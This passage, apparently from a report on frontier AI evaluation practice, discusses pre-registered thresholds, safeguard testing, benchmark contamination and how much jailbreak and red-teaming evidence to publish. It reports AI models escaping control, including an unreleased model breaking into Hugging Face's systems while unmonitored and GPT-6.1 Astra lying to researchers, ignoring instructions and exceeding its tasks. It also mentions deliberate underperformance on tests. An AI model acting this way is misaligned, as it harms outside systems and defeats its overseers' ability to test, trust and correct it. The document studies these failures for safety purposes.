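Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, used it to score the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports. No report even partly met the other seven. These included 6(ii), since none of the developers had given concrete conditions that would have reversed its conclusion.

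Two of the companies had done part of this. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" that it used internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for many individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a verdict. Reed and colleagues, who sent their scores to the companies for comment, warn that three reports from one season may not represent the industry now. More recent evidence is less specific. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) reported that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority over decisions.

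### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

A developer could meet every STREAM criterion and still be wrong about what its tests measure. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to publish the assumptions that connect a test score to a claim of safety and to defend them to outside experts.

For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions. The first is that the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. The second is that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous thing by some other route. The third is that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability, so that a low score doesn't just reflect poor prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model.

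Developers also use tests on today's models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. This requires the further assumptions that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap will be long enough for someone to notice them and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can justify these assumptions at present, because no method can predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

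They are more optimistic about using proxy tasks to assess misuse by people than to assess AI systems that act on their own. Experts can study what a terrorist would need to do, and evaluators can give themselves better access to the model than the terrorist would have. An AI system acting alone might cause harm in ways no human would think of, without needing the skill the proxy task measures.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators could halt development if an evaluation showed unacceptable danger, or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They believe that several of these assumptions can't currently be justified at all, so a regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have to stop the most advanced work now. Many people who would support publishing the assumptions would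 reject that consequence. But developers could publish them without the rule for halting development, and the list would be useful even if nothing stopped when an assumption looked weak.

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI had been required to write down and defend its estimate of the model's abilities, somebody might have challenged it, though outside reviewers might have made the same mistake.

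### Results with and without safeguards

How dangerous a model looks also depends on whether developers test it before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Testing before safeguards are added estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Testing afterwards gives only a minimum estimate of what an attacker can get from the product on sale, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

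Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both. Their four models show what each result leaves out. GPT-4o and o1 knew about equally much chemistry, so a report on ability alone would have treated them alike, although GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests several times as often. A report on refusals alone would have treated o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro alike, although o1 would have been more dangerous in the hands of someone who got past its safeguards. (Bowen and colleagues had no access to the versions without safeguards. They used multiple-choice questions that the models almost never refused, which gives a lower bound on ability.)

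A review of company practice found that developers rarely published results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, without defining the term, and did not report results with safeguards in place. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta published one sentence about its weapons testing for Llama 3.1, saying that it had found no meaningful uplift but not which version it had tested.

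A developer can test whether a model is able to help someone build a weapon and whether it refuses to. Committing to report both results prevents the developer from publishing only the one that looks better. One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, and refusals hardly matter if the model can't help anyone build a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusals are still evidence of whether the safeguards will be good enough for a later, more capable model. That is true, but preventing selective publication is a stronger reason to report both.

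They also acknowledge that, to run the first test, a developer may have to build a version of the model that refuses nothing, which somebody could steal. A result from testing with safeguards in place needs a threshold too. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

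### Thresholds that moved near a release

OpenAI commits to its thresholds in advance, but it has sometimes revised them very close to a launch. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the thresholds, is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI published its safety report on o3 the next day. It presumably ran most of the o3 tests before the new version came out, so readers can't tell from the dates whether it settled the thresholds before it knew the results.

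The new version also made the commitment more conditional. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its safety standards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One reason for such a clause is that one company's restraint achieves less if the same ability is available elsewhere. But anyone relying on the commitment has to guess what OpenAI's competitors will do.

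Later in 2025, several companies changed how they interpreted their biology tests. Zach Stein-Perlman observed on the forum LessWrong that within about three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had gone from saying their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to saying their most powerful models might have them. He had argued earlier that the companies' test reports didn't support their denials, so he saw the new position as partly a correction.

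Anthropic responded with stricter precautions, called AI Safety Level 3. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought this largely justified, because existing tests showed that the risk was plausible but couldn't establish much more. Whether to act on such a result depends on where the burden of proof lies. In the invented refusal test described earlier, the verdict was "not established". A developer that must show danger before it acts would release that model, while one that must rule danger out would hold it back or add safeguards. If a plan doesn't state the burden of proof, the most common kind of result can be read either way.

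OpenAI applied the more cautious rule to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Eleven days later, before deciding whether Astra was over the threshold, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company did so because models had become riskier to train and test internally, and because it wanted a framework that covered monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. Constantin adds that most of the existing framework dated from December 2023.

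The changes OpenAI described were stricter and took substantial time and computing power. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that wanted an easier standard for Astra is unlikely to have started with these changes.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra also did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser. OpenAI changed the test after the first result, but it explained why, and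 the new test could have made Astra look less dangerous.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Crossing the threshold had delayed the release and led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still launched Astra within four weeks of the first warning. OpenAI based its final decision on its judgment that the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In support, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI did not give the scores at which it would have withheld Astra, so readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of, say, 85% would also have been enough.

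### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and gone beyond the tasks it was given. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

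Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had a standard before it tested the model. On 18 August it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and on 1 September it mentioned strengthened alignment "thresholds". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, refers to an alignment evaluation that can block a model.

None of this shows what the standard was. OpenAI may have fixed a maximum rate of deception, or required each model to behave at least as well as the last, or senior staff may have looked at the results and decided that they were bad enough. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" fits all three. The choice of standard will matter for later models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that when developers judge a model's abilities only against other models, each small increase can look acceptable while the total becomes dangerous.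 The same could happen with deception if developers always compare each model with the previous one.

Still, the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests could stop a launch. Cancelling a model weeks before release costs money and invites bad publicity, so OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to find the results acceptable, and it was free to reinterpret them. The decision is weaker evidence for fixing thresholds in advance, because OpenAI might have made it by judgment alone. If OpenAI had given its criteria to a government institute before testing, the institute could now confirm whether OpenAI applied them or relied on judgment alone.

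### When a threshold ought to change

Developers can reasonably object that early thresholds are guesses. Developers writing a framework in 2023 could not anticipate the models of 2026, and a benchmark on which a model scores 100% can no longer distinguish that model from a better one. Evaluators also learn during testing that some evidence deserves more weight than they expected. A developer that must keep to its first thresholds may have to release a model that worries its own staff, or withhold one because of a test that turned out to be meaningless. It might also protect itself by setting very high or vague thresholds.

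Reed and colleagues accept much of this, and recognise that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They want the developer to publicly register an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. They don't ask for binding thresholds, and the developer can revise the set as it learns more. STREAM likewise lets developers change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

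If a developer dates and explains each change to its threshold, readers can see whether it made the change before or after it had the results, and whether its reasons would apply to any model or only to the one it wanted to sell. This won't restrain a company that is willing to justify any change. A more demanding practice would be to report the verdict under both the old and new thresholds, much as Williams and colleagues published both their original and corrected forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour. Readers would then know whether the release depended on the change, and could examine the reasons much more closely if it did.

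## Which findings to withhold, and the case against withholding

An evaluator who has tested a model against a threshold still has to decide how much of the evidence to publish. Some of it, such as a working attack on the model or correct answers to questions about weapons, could help people do harm. Other material is harmless to read, but publishing it would spoil the test because developers could train their models on the questions.

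Evaluators need to distinguish withholding to prevent misuse from withholding to keep a test valid, because the two lead to different decisions. Evaluators should usually tell a developer about an attack on its model before telling anyone else, but outside evaluators should keep their secret test questions from the developer above all. Test questions also become safe to publish once evaluators stop using them, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous.

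### What the Canadian guidance would hold back

The Canadian AI Safety Institute covered both reasons in guidance published in 2026 by its parent department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, openness is the default. Evaluators should at least explain what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest. They should consider withholding three kinds of material:

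- datasets with dangerous contents, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks;
- what they learned from attacking the model, including any jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards);
- test questions that could end up in the training data of later models.

Evaluators would withhold the dangerous datasets and the attacks to prevent misuse, and the questions to protect the test. ISED also suggests what to publish instead. Evaluators can describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples. They can describe an attack in general terms and send the details to the developer or a government institute. They can publish some test questions and keep the rest private.

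The guidance is less helpful in hard cases. For public reports on misuse, ISED tells evaluators to withhold every feature of the measures, methods and test sets that could assist malicious actors. Taken literally, this covers almost everything, since even knowing which model failed helps an attacker decide where to start. ISED asks for careful analysis of what readers could infer, but doesn't say how useful a detail must be to attackers before evaluators should withhold it.

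### Contamination and canary strings

Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, so benchmark questions published online can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then score well because it has memorised the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, warns that this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers who spend years trying to improve their scores on a popular benchmark also tend to settle on methods that suit that particular benchmark, which also inflates their scores.

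Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as when the model has memorised the answers to a virology test. It can also lead to the worse mistake of judging a model safer than it is, as when the model has learned to refuse the exact requests in a refusal test.

One defence is a canary string, a unique run of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on LessWrong, other benchmarks later added their own strings, many of which contain the BIG-bench string so that a filter for the original would catch them too.

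It is unclear how well this has worked. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce the BIG-bench string, as could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The same post reports that Google chooses not to filter by canary string and removes benchmark material in other ways. A model that can recite the string may therefore have learned it from a blog post about evaluation without having seen the questions.

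Many benchmarks have no canary. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, notes that four of the best-known benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, lack one. Without a canary, evaluators have to look for indirect signs of contamination, which are weak when a model has seen the material only once or twice. One published method, which examines a model's internal activity, scored 54.0 and 51.9 in those cases, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

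Canaries can also help detect a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, attached the same string to the public files and to every private question. If a model reproduces the string and its developer never had the public files, the private questions have probably leaked. But an outsider can rarely establish what a developer has collected from the web. A second string, used only on the private questions, would have made a leak easier to infer.

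### How many questions to hold out

Keeping some questions private is a more reliable defence. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is a likely explanation, and the private score is still usable. Evaluators disagree about how many private questions this takes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, of which 100 are private. A model gets 90% of the public questions right and 80% of the private ones. The standard error of the difference is

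√(0.90 × 0.10 / 900 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.041

so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. The evaluator can barely tell it from chance, and would miss a smaller one. With 500 private questions the margin falls to about 4.4 points.

The comparison also assumes that training on the public questions doesn't raise the private score. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones and train on those, which would raise both scores and hide the gap. ISED therefore argues that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large share of the questions, though it calls the right amount "an open question under active debate".

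Holding out more questions makes mistakes in them harder to catch, because outsiders can't check questions they can't see. If someone writing a private test chooses questions that measure the wrong thing, as Gringras first did for sycophancy, nobody else may notice.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination by how the answer reaches the model, and says that even complete secrecy prevents only one of them.

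| Kind | How the model gets the answer | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It saw the question in training | Keep the question private |
| Derivative | It saw the document from which someone wrote the question | Ask questions that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction, but the outcome was known before training ended | Ask about things that are still unresolved |
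| Distributional | It saw many questions built on the same pattern | Change the names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | It finds the answer during the test, for example online | Cut off the network and read the transcripts |

Experts usually write tests of dangerous knowledge from published research, which raises concerns about derivative contamination. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure. If the fear is that a model could explain the virology literature to a novice, a model that has read the literature does have the worrying ability. The same score could be misleading for evaluators who fear that the model could solve new problems in the laboratory.

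Evaluators seldom report how they dealt with any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers check system cards, benchmark papers and other evaluation reports against a pre-registered coding manual. Of the 38 usable documents, 5% fully reported on direct contamination and 21% mentioned it at all. None covered all five kinds. The readers often disagreed about how to code a document, so these percentages are rough. Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data.

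### How an evaluation can spread dangerous abilities

Withholding material to prevent misuse is more controversial. In 2023, researchers who urged developers to test for dangerous abilities also warned that the tests could spread those abilities. Someone could train another model on a dataset of questions and answers about weapons. The prompts and training methods that bring out a dangerous skill in one model may also work on similar models. The dangerous models that some evaluators build for study are also a hazard.

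Publishing a result could do harm even if the evaluator withholds the method. The 2023 warning cited a saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Similarly, a government that learns that AI can help to design a new weapon might start a programme to build one.

The case for withholding rests on four premises: attackers lack the detail, they would use it if they had it, withholding it delays them, and the loss to defenders and to science is smaller than the harm avoided. Someone who is 70% confident of each premise, and treats them as independent, would be only about 24% confident that all four are true. That might be enough to justify withholding a finding if the worst outcome were a pandemic, but not if it were an embarrassing answer from a chatbot.

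### Whether attackers lack the detail and would use it

In computer security, it has become much harder to argue that attackers lack the detail. Otto (2026) describes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 sites. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher and that attackers can run them too. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, used to tell new colleagues that confidential reports deserved special treatment, but no longer thinks the reasons hold.

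Attackers may not even need a full description. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who knew only roughly what a newly reported flaw was about. Madhavapeddy's AI agents still found it, and Madhavapeddy could have exploited it well before the public fix came out.

These are individual cases, and they concern flaws that an AI agent can look for in code and test on a computer. Jailbreaks are similar in that an attacker can try one and immediately see whether it works. In biology, by contrast, a person who gets a wrong instruction from a chatbot may discover the mistake only after weeks in a laboratory, if at all. Mid-2025 models often gave the novices in the Massachusetts trial wrong advice, so a grading guide in which experts had marked the correct steps would have given them information they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Withholding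 such a guide may offer less protection as models improve.

There is some direct evidence that attackers use what others publish. Fortune (2025) describes a Google report in which a group tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini, Google's AI model. According to Computer Weekly, Google had seen only a "handful" of such cases, all low-effort. Google Cloud later reported that attackers were moving beyond the uses seen in 2024 and that some had begun building AI into their malware.

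So people do copy published jailbreaks, though Google could count only the attempts it noticed, and careless users are the easiest to notice. These counts are little help in judging the risk from weapons capable of mass killing. Very few people would want to use such a weapon, but even one of them could carry out an attack with the right information.

### Whether a delay is worth its cost

If attackers can find a flaw themselves within days, withholding it delays them by only a few days. Madhavapeddy's experience also weakens the case for a common compromise, in which the evaluator describes the general kind of attack but withholds the details. If an AI agent can work out the details from a general description, this compromise protects less than it used to.

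Security specialists disagree about how to respond. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's view that software projects need to fix flaws and release the fixes faster. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust. The two views are compatible. A delay of a few days is worth very little unless the developer uses it to fix the flaw.

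Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made this condition part of a general theory in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and how likely others are to discover the same thing independently. They accepted that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, but warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. AI agents have since made independent discovery more likely, which favours publication, but they haven't made every weakness easier to defend against, which may favour withholding.

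Withholding findings also makes work harder for defenders and other researchers. Defenders can't build a filter from attacks they have never seen, which is partly why Ganguli and colleagues released their red-teaming conversations. Secrecy prevents other researchers from finding out that a result was wrong or no longer applies. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested previously published jailbreaks and could not always reproduce the reported success rates. Some of the original studies counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and some had tested older and weaker models. If those studies had kept their methods secret, their figures would have been much harder to question.

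In practice, however, researchers often don't check one another's work even when it is open to them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, but it suggests that withholding may harm science less than the theory implies. The harm would be greater in a field where such checks were routine.

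Navaie proposes keeping the evidence open while restricting the details that confer a dangerous ability. Drug companies do something similar when they publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. This works well when the evidence can be separated from those details, as a refusal rate can be from the prompts behind it, but less well when readers need to see the dangerous answer to judge whether the evaluator scored it correctly. Navaie also warns that an undefined exception for information hazards could become a cover for selective secrecy.

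### The objection from computer security

Security researchers have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole its design. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain why most of the field came to agree. They concede that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder. But people who rely on secrecy become overconfident, and a system that outsiders can't examine tends to keep its faults. A weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, and someone else may find it.

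Public demonstrations can also change behaviour when warnings have failed. Hall and colleagues describe how organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, although some experts doubted that the anonymity would hold. The organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. An evaluator who says that a safeguard is weak without showing how it failed may get as little attention as those experts did.

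Secrecy also benefits the company whose product failed. Software companies used to respond to reports of flaws with lawsuits and attacks on the researchers' reputations, and some still do. Hall and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where the terms of service of many popular products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. A developer that decides what counts as an information hazard can easily include its own failures.

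Security researchers generally tell the company first and publish later, so this tradition doesn't support publishing everything at once. Hall and colleagues therefore object mainly to permanent secrecy and to secrecy as a system's main protection.

The best reply is that an AI model is harder to fix than ordinary software. A software company can usually correct the faulty code and send out an update. A language model has no single faulty line, so the developer has to retrain it or add filters, and a reworded version of the attack may still work. Biologists are cautious about publishing because nobody can patch the human body. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion, which builds on an argument by Jeff Kaufman, that biosecurity may therefore be a better comparison than software.

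The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The developer can't recall or update the copies, so an attack published today may still work on them years later. Coordinated disclosure relies on a fix eventually making publication safe, but for these models publication may never become safe.

But this reply only justifies withholding the method. A company about to build a product on an open-weight model needs to know that the model's safeguards fail, because no fix is coming. It can add its own filters or choose another model. The overall failure rate is enough for that decision, and an evaluator can publish it without the prompts.

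The comparison with software also fails for measurement. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that once people know how a system will be measured, they optimise for the measure, which then becomes less useful. They know of no good parallel in security, where publishing a system's design doesn't make it work less well. A security researcher could therefore reject every argument for secrecy based on misuse and still agree that evaluators should hide some of their test questions.

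### How MLCommons decided what to publish

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that maintains AI benchmarks, had to make all these choices for a benchmark it released in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. They sent each request in plain form, then rewrote it with jailbreaks and sent it again, and a group of AI models judged whether the answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the plain requests to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

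Published results can't be recalled, so Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible. They judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. Most people who read about a jailbreak are curious or want to fix it, so a test based on typical harm would favour publishing almost everything. Counting only realistic harms keeps reviewers from withholding almost everything, since an imaginative reviewer can connect nearly any result to a catastrophe.

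For each hazard category they considered:

- how severe the harm would be, and how many people it would affect;
- whether anyone could reverse it;
- whether the content has any lawful purpose;
- whether attackers mainly lack information or mainly lack materials;
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are.

Maple and colleagues state their decisions clearly but don't say how much weight each consideration carries, so another team could use the same list and reach a different decision.

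| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Each model's name, overall grade and change under attack | Each model's results by hazard or by type of attack |
| Hazards | Results for each category, averaged over all eight models | The answers themselves |
| Attacks | Broad categories and their average success | The specific attacks, rewritten requests and code |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and cut-offs |

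MLCommons keeps the full evidence for authorised reviewers. It withheld the attacks both to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training models against those specific attacks. Only the second reason applies to the judge. A developer that knew exactly how the judge worked could train a model to satisfy it without making the model any safer.

Hiding the attacks makes an attacker do more work, even though MLCommons invented none of them. They came from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find many of them. But Maple and colleagues had tried different versions of each attack on three models and kept the most successful, and a list of those versions would spare an attacker that testing. The choice of attack matters, since on the published averages, attacks in the most effective category produced unsafe answers 35.7%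 of the time, compared with 12–15% in four other categories.

The quality of the test is less well protected. Maple and colleagues took the original requests from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts, so developers could already have trained their models to refuse them. Such training could make a model look safer when tested without jailbreaks and exaggerate how much the jailbreaks reduce its safety. MLCommons plans to take future requests from its private set.

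### Why weapons and child exploitation are treated differently

Two of the 11 categories received the closest scrutiny, including the one MLCommons calls "indiscriminate weapons". The worst outcome in that category is catastrophic and hard to contain, and the need for specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to causing it. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed about this category than an average over all the models. An attacker could use a ranking of the models to choose which one to download, and nobody could withdraw that model afterwards.

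The other category is child sexual exploitation, the only one whose content has no lawful purpose. A ranking could help an offender choose a model. But child-safety experts consulted by MLCommons advised that results for each model would be valuable to the organisations that respond to such abuse. Maple and colleagues therefore expect to publish them in future.

The decisions differ mainly because of who could use the results. Child-protection organisations already deal with this abuse and could act on a list of weak models. Maple and colleagues mention no comparable group that needs a public ranking for weapons, and the worst possible harm from weapons is far larger. MLCommons could learn this only by asking the people who would use the results, since the hazard alone would not have shown it.

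### Why the detailed results have to wait

MLCommons adopted a further condition that one of its member organisations suggested. It will publish a model's results in a hazard category only with a margin of error, because a mistake in something so sensitive could do real damage. Version 1.0 can't meet this condition, so MLCommons withheld the results for all 11 categories.

One problem is that each model received only 24 plain requests per category. A model that answers 12% of such requests unsafely still has about a 5% chance of answering all 24 safely. Rewriting the same 24 requests with many jailbreaks produces more answers, but it doesn't show how the model would handle other requests.

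The automated judge is a bigger problem. In a check against human judgments, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. It also gives only a yes or no, with no confidence score. Maple and colleagues could have calculated a margin of error for the small sample, but that margin would have left out the judge's mistakes and made the results look more certain than they were.

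The published figures suggest that these mistakes are even harder to correct for. In the human check, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers and more than 80% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks in the benchmark. The error rates from the check therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, probably because the answers in the check were harder to judge, so nobody can use them to correct the benchmark's results.

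MLCommons applied its condition only to results for a single model in a single category, although the same judge scored all the other results it published. For violent crime without a jailbreak, MLCommons reports an average of 1.56%, with no margin of error. With eight models and 24 requests, that is 3 answers out of 192, and one misjudged answer would change it by a third. The overall results for named models are also open to doubt. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models were robust, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave answers that the judge scored wrongly. One attack used prompts written by another of the eight models, which may have made that model look worse. MLCommons noticed the overlap only after the test, and disclosed it.

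Maple and colleagues defend the overall grades by arguing that comparing every model with the same reference model cancels some of the judge's errors. They acknowledge that this would not cancel errors that affect some models more than others. A stricter standard is well justified where a mistake could direct offenders to a model or lead to a false accusation against its developer, but there is less reason to have no error margins elsewhere.

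MLCommons plans to use more requests and a better judge in later versions. If a model gives unsafe answers to about 15% of the requests in a category, an evaluator needs about 200 different requests to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, even with a perfect judge. That is roughly eight times as many as in version 1.0.

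## Releasing findings to different audiences

MLCommons published one account of its benchmark and kept a fuller one for authorised reviewers. Evaluators who find a weakness in a model usually need a third account for the developer that has to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum and Navaie have each proposed a scheme for deciding what each audience should get. Both are recommendations, and the Forum's covers only biology.

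### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) recommends that evaluators share an item more widely only if they are highly confident that it won't help attackers or give them ideas. It sets out the early thinking of the Forum's member firms after discussions with experts. The Forum is an industry-backed non-profit. At a hearing in June 2026, its director, Meserole (2026), named its six member firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

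| Audience | What it normally receives | What may move to another tier, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the method, participants' backgrounds, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Tier 2: trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Full descriptions of the feared attacks, detailed interpretation of the results, outline of how the evaluators enhanced the model |
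| Tier 3: the developer and others who have to act, such as security agencies | Training data, private question sets | Specific weaknesses of a particular model |

The result can change the tier for eight of the 18 items, including the model's name. The Forum wants evaluators to name a model that is already public, because outside security experts may then be able to help. But it tells them not to publish the name if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both instructions apply to a public model with such a weakness, and the Forum doesn't say which to follow.

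Evaluators may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a period they set in advance, such as the Forum's example of 12 months. A time limit stops a developer from keeping a finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the fault. However, the Forum also says in the same document that findings which point to an exploitable weakness should stay private until someone fixes it. The two rules could conflict for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

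Many of the experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model's performance, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools, and keep the rest within trusted networks. Even the number of hours would be useful, because a low score means much less after an afternoon's work than after a month's, and readers of a public report often can't tell how much work was done.

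The Frontier Model Forum doesn't explain who decides which people and organisations are trusted. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, its own members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum reported in a later progress update that they had done so, and that the material included collections of jailbreaks. This is probably good for safety, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But a company's largest competitors may therefore see evidence that an independent academic can't.

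### Navaie's disclosure ladder

In the code of research practice that Navaie proposed in July 2026, the "disclosure ladder" has four levels:

- **Public:** the code, the data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure and the overall results.
- **Public with redactions:** the same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason for removing them.
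- **Controlled access:** sensitive material for vetted outsiders who want to repeat the study or attack the model themselves.
- **Delayed release:** an immediate announcement that the material exists and why it is secret, followed by the material itself when the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

The levels of staged release differ in three separate ways. Redaction changes what evaluators release, controlled access changes who receives it, and delay changes when they release it. Evaluators can combine these methods, for instance by giving a jailbreak to vetted researchers now and to everyone in a year.

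A hypothetical evaluation shows how the two schemes differ. An outside evaluator uses 150 private questions about problems in virology laboratories to test a chatbot that is already on sale. The chatbot scores 45%, while human experts average 25%. The evaluator also finds a jailbreak that makes the chatbot answer questions it normally refuses. Neither scheme was written for this case, so some of the entries below depend on interpretation.

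| Item | Under the Forum's tiers | On Navaie's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and the comparison with experts | Public, unless the finding is itself too sensitive | Public |
| The model's name | Public because the model is on sale, or private because of the jailbreak | Public |
| One example question | Public, without the name of the virus | Public with redactions |
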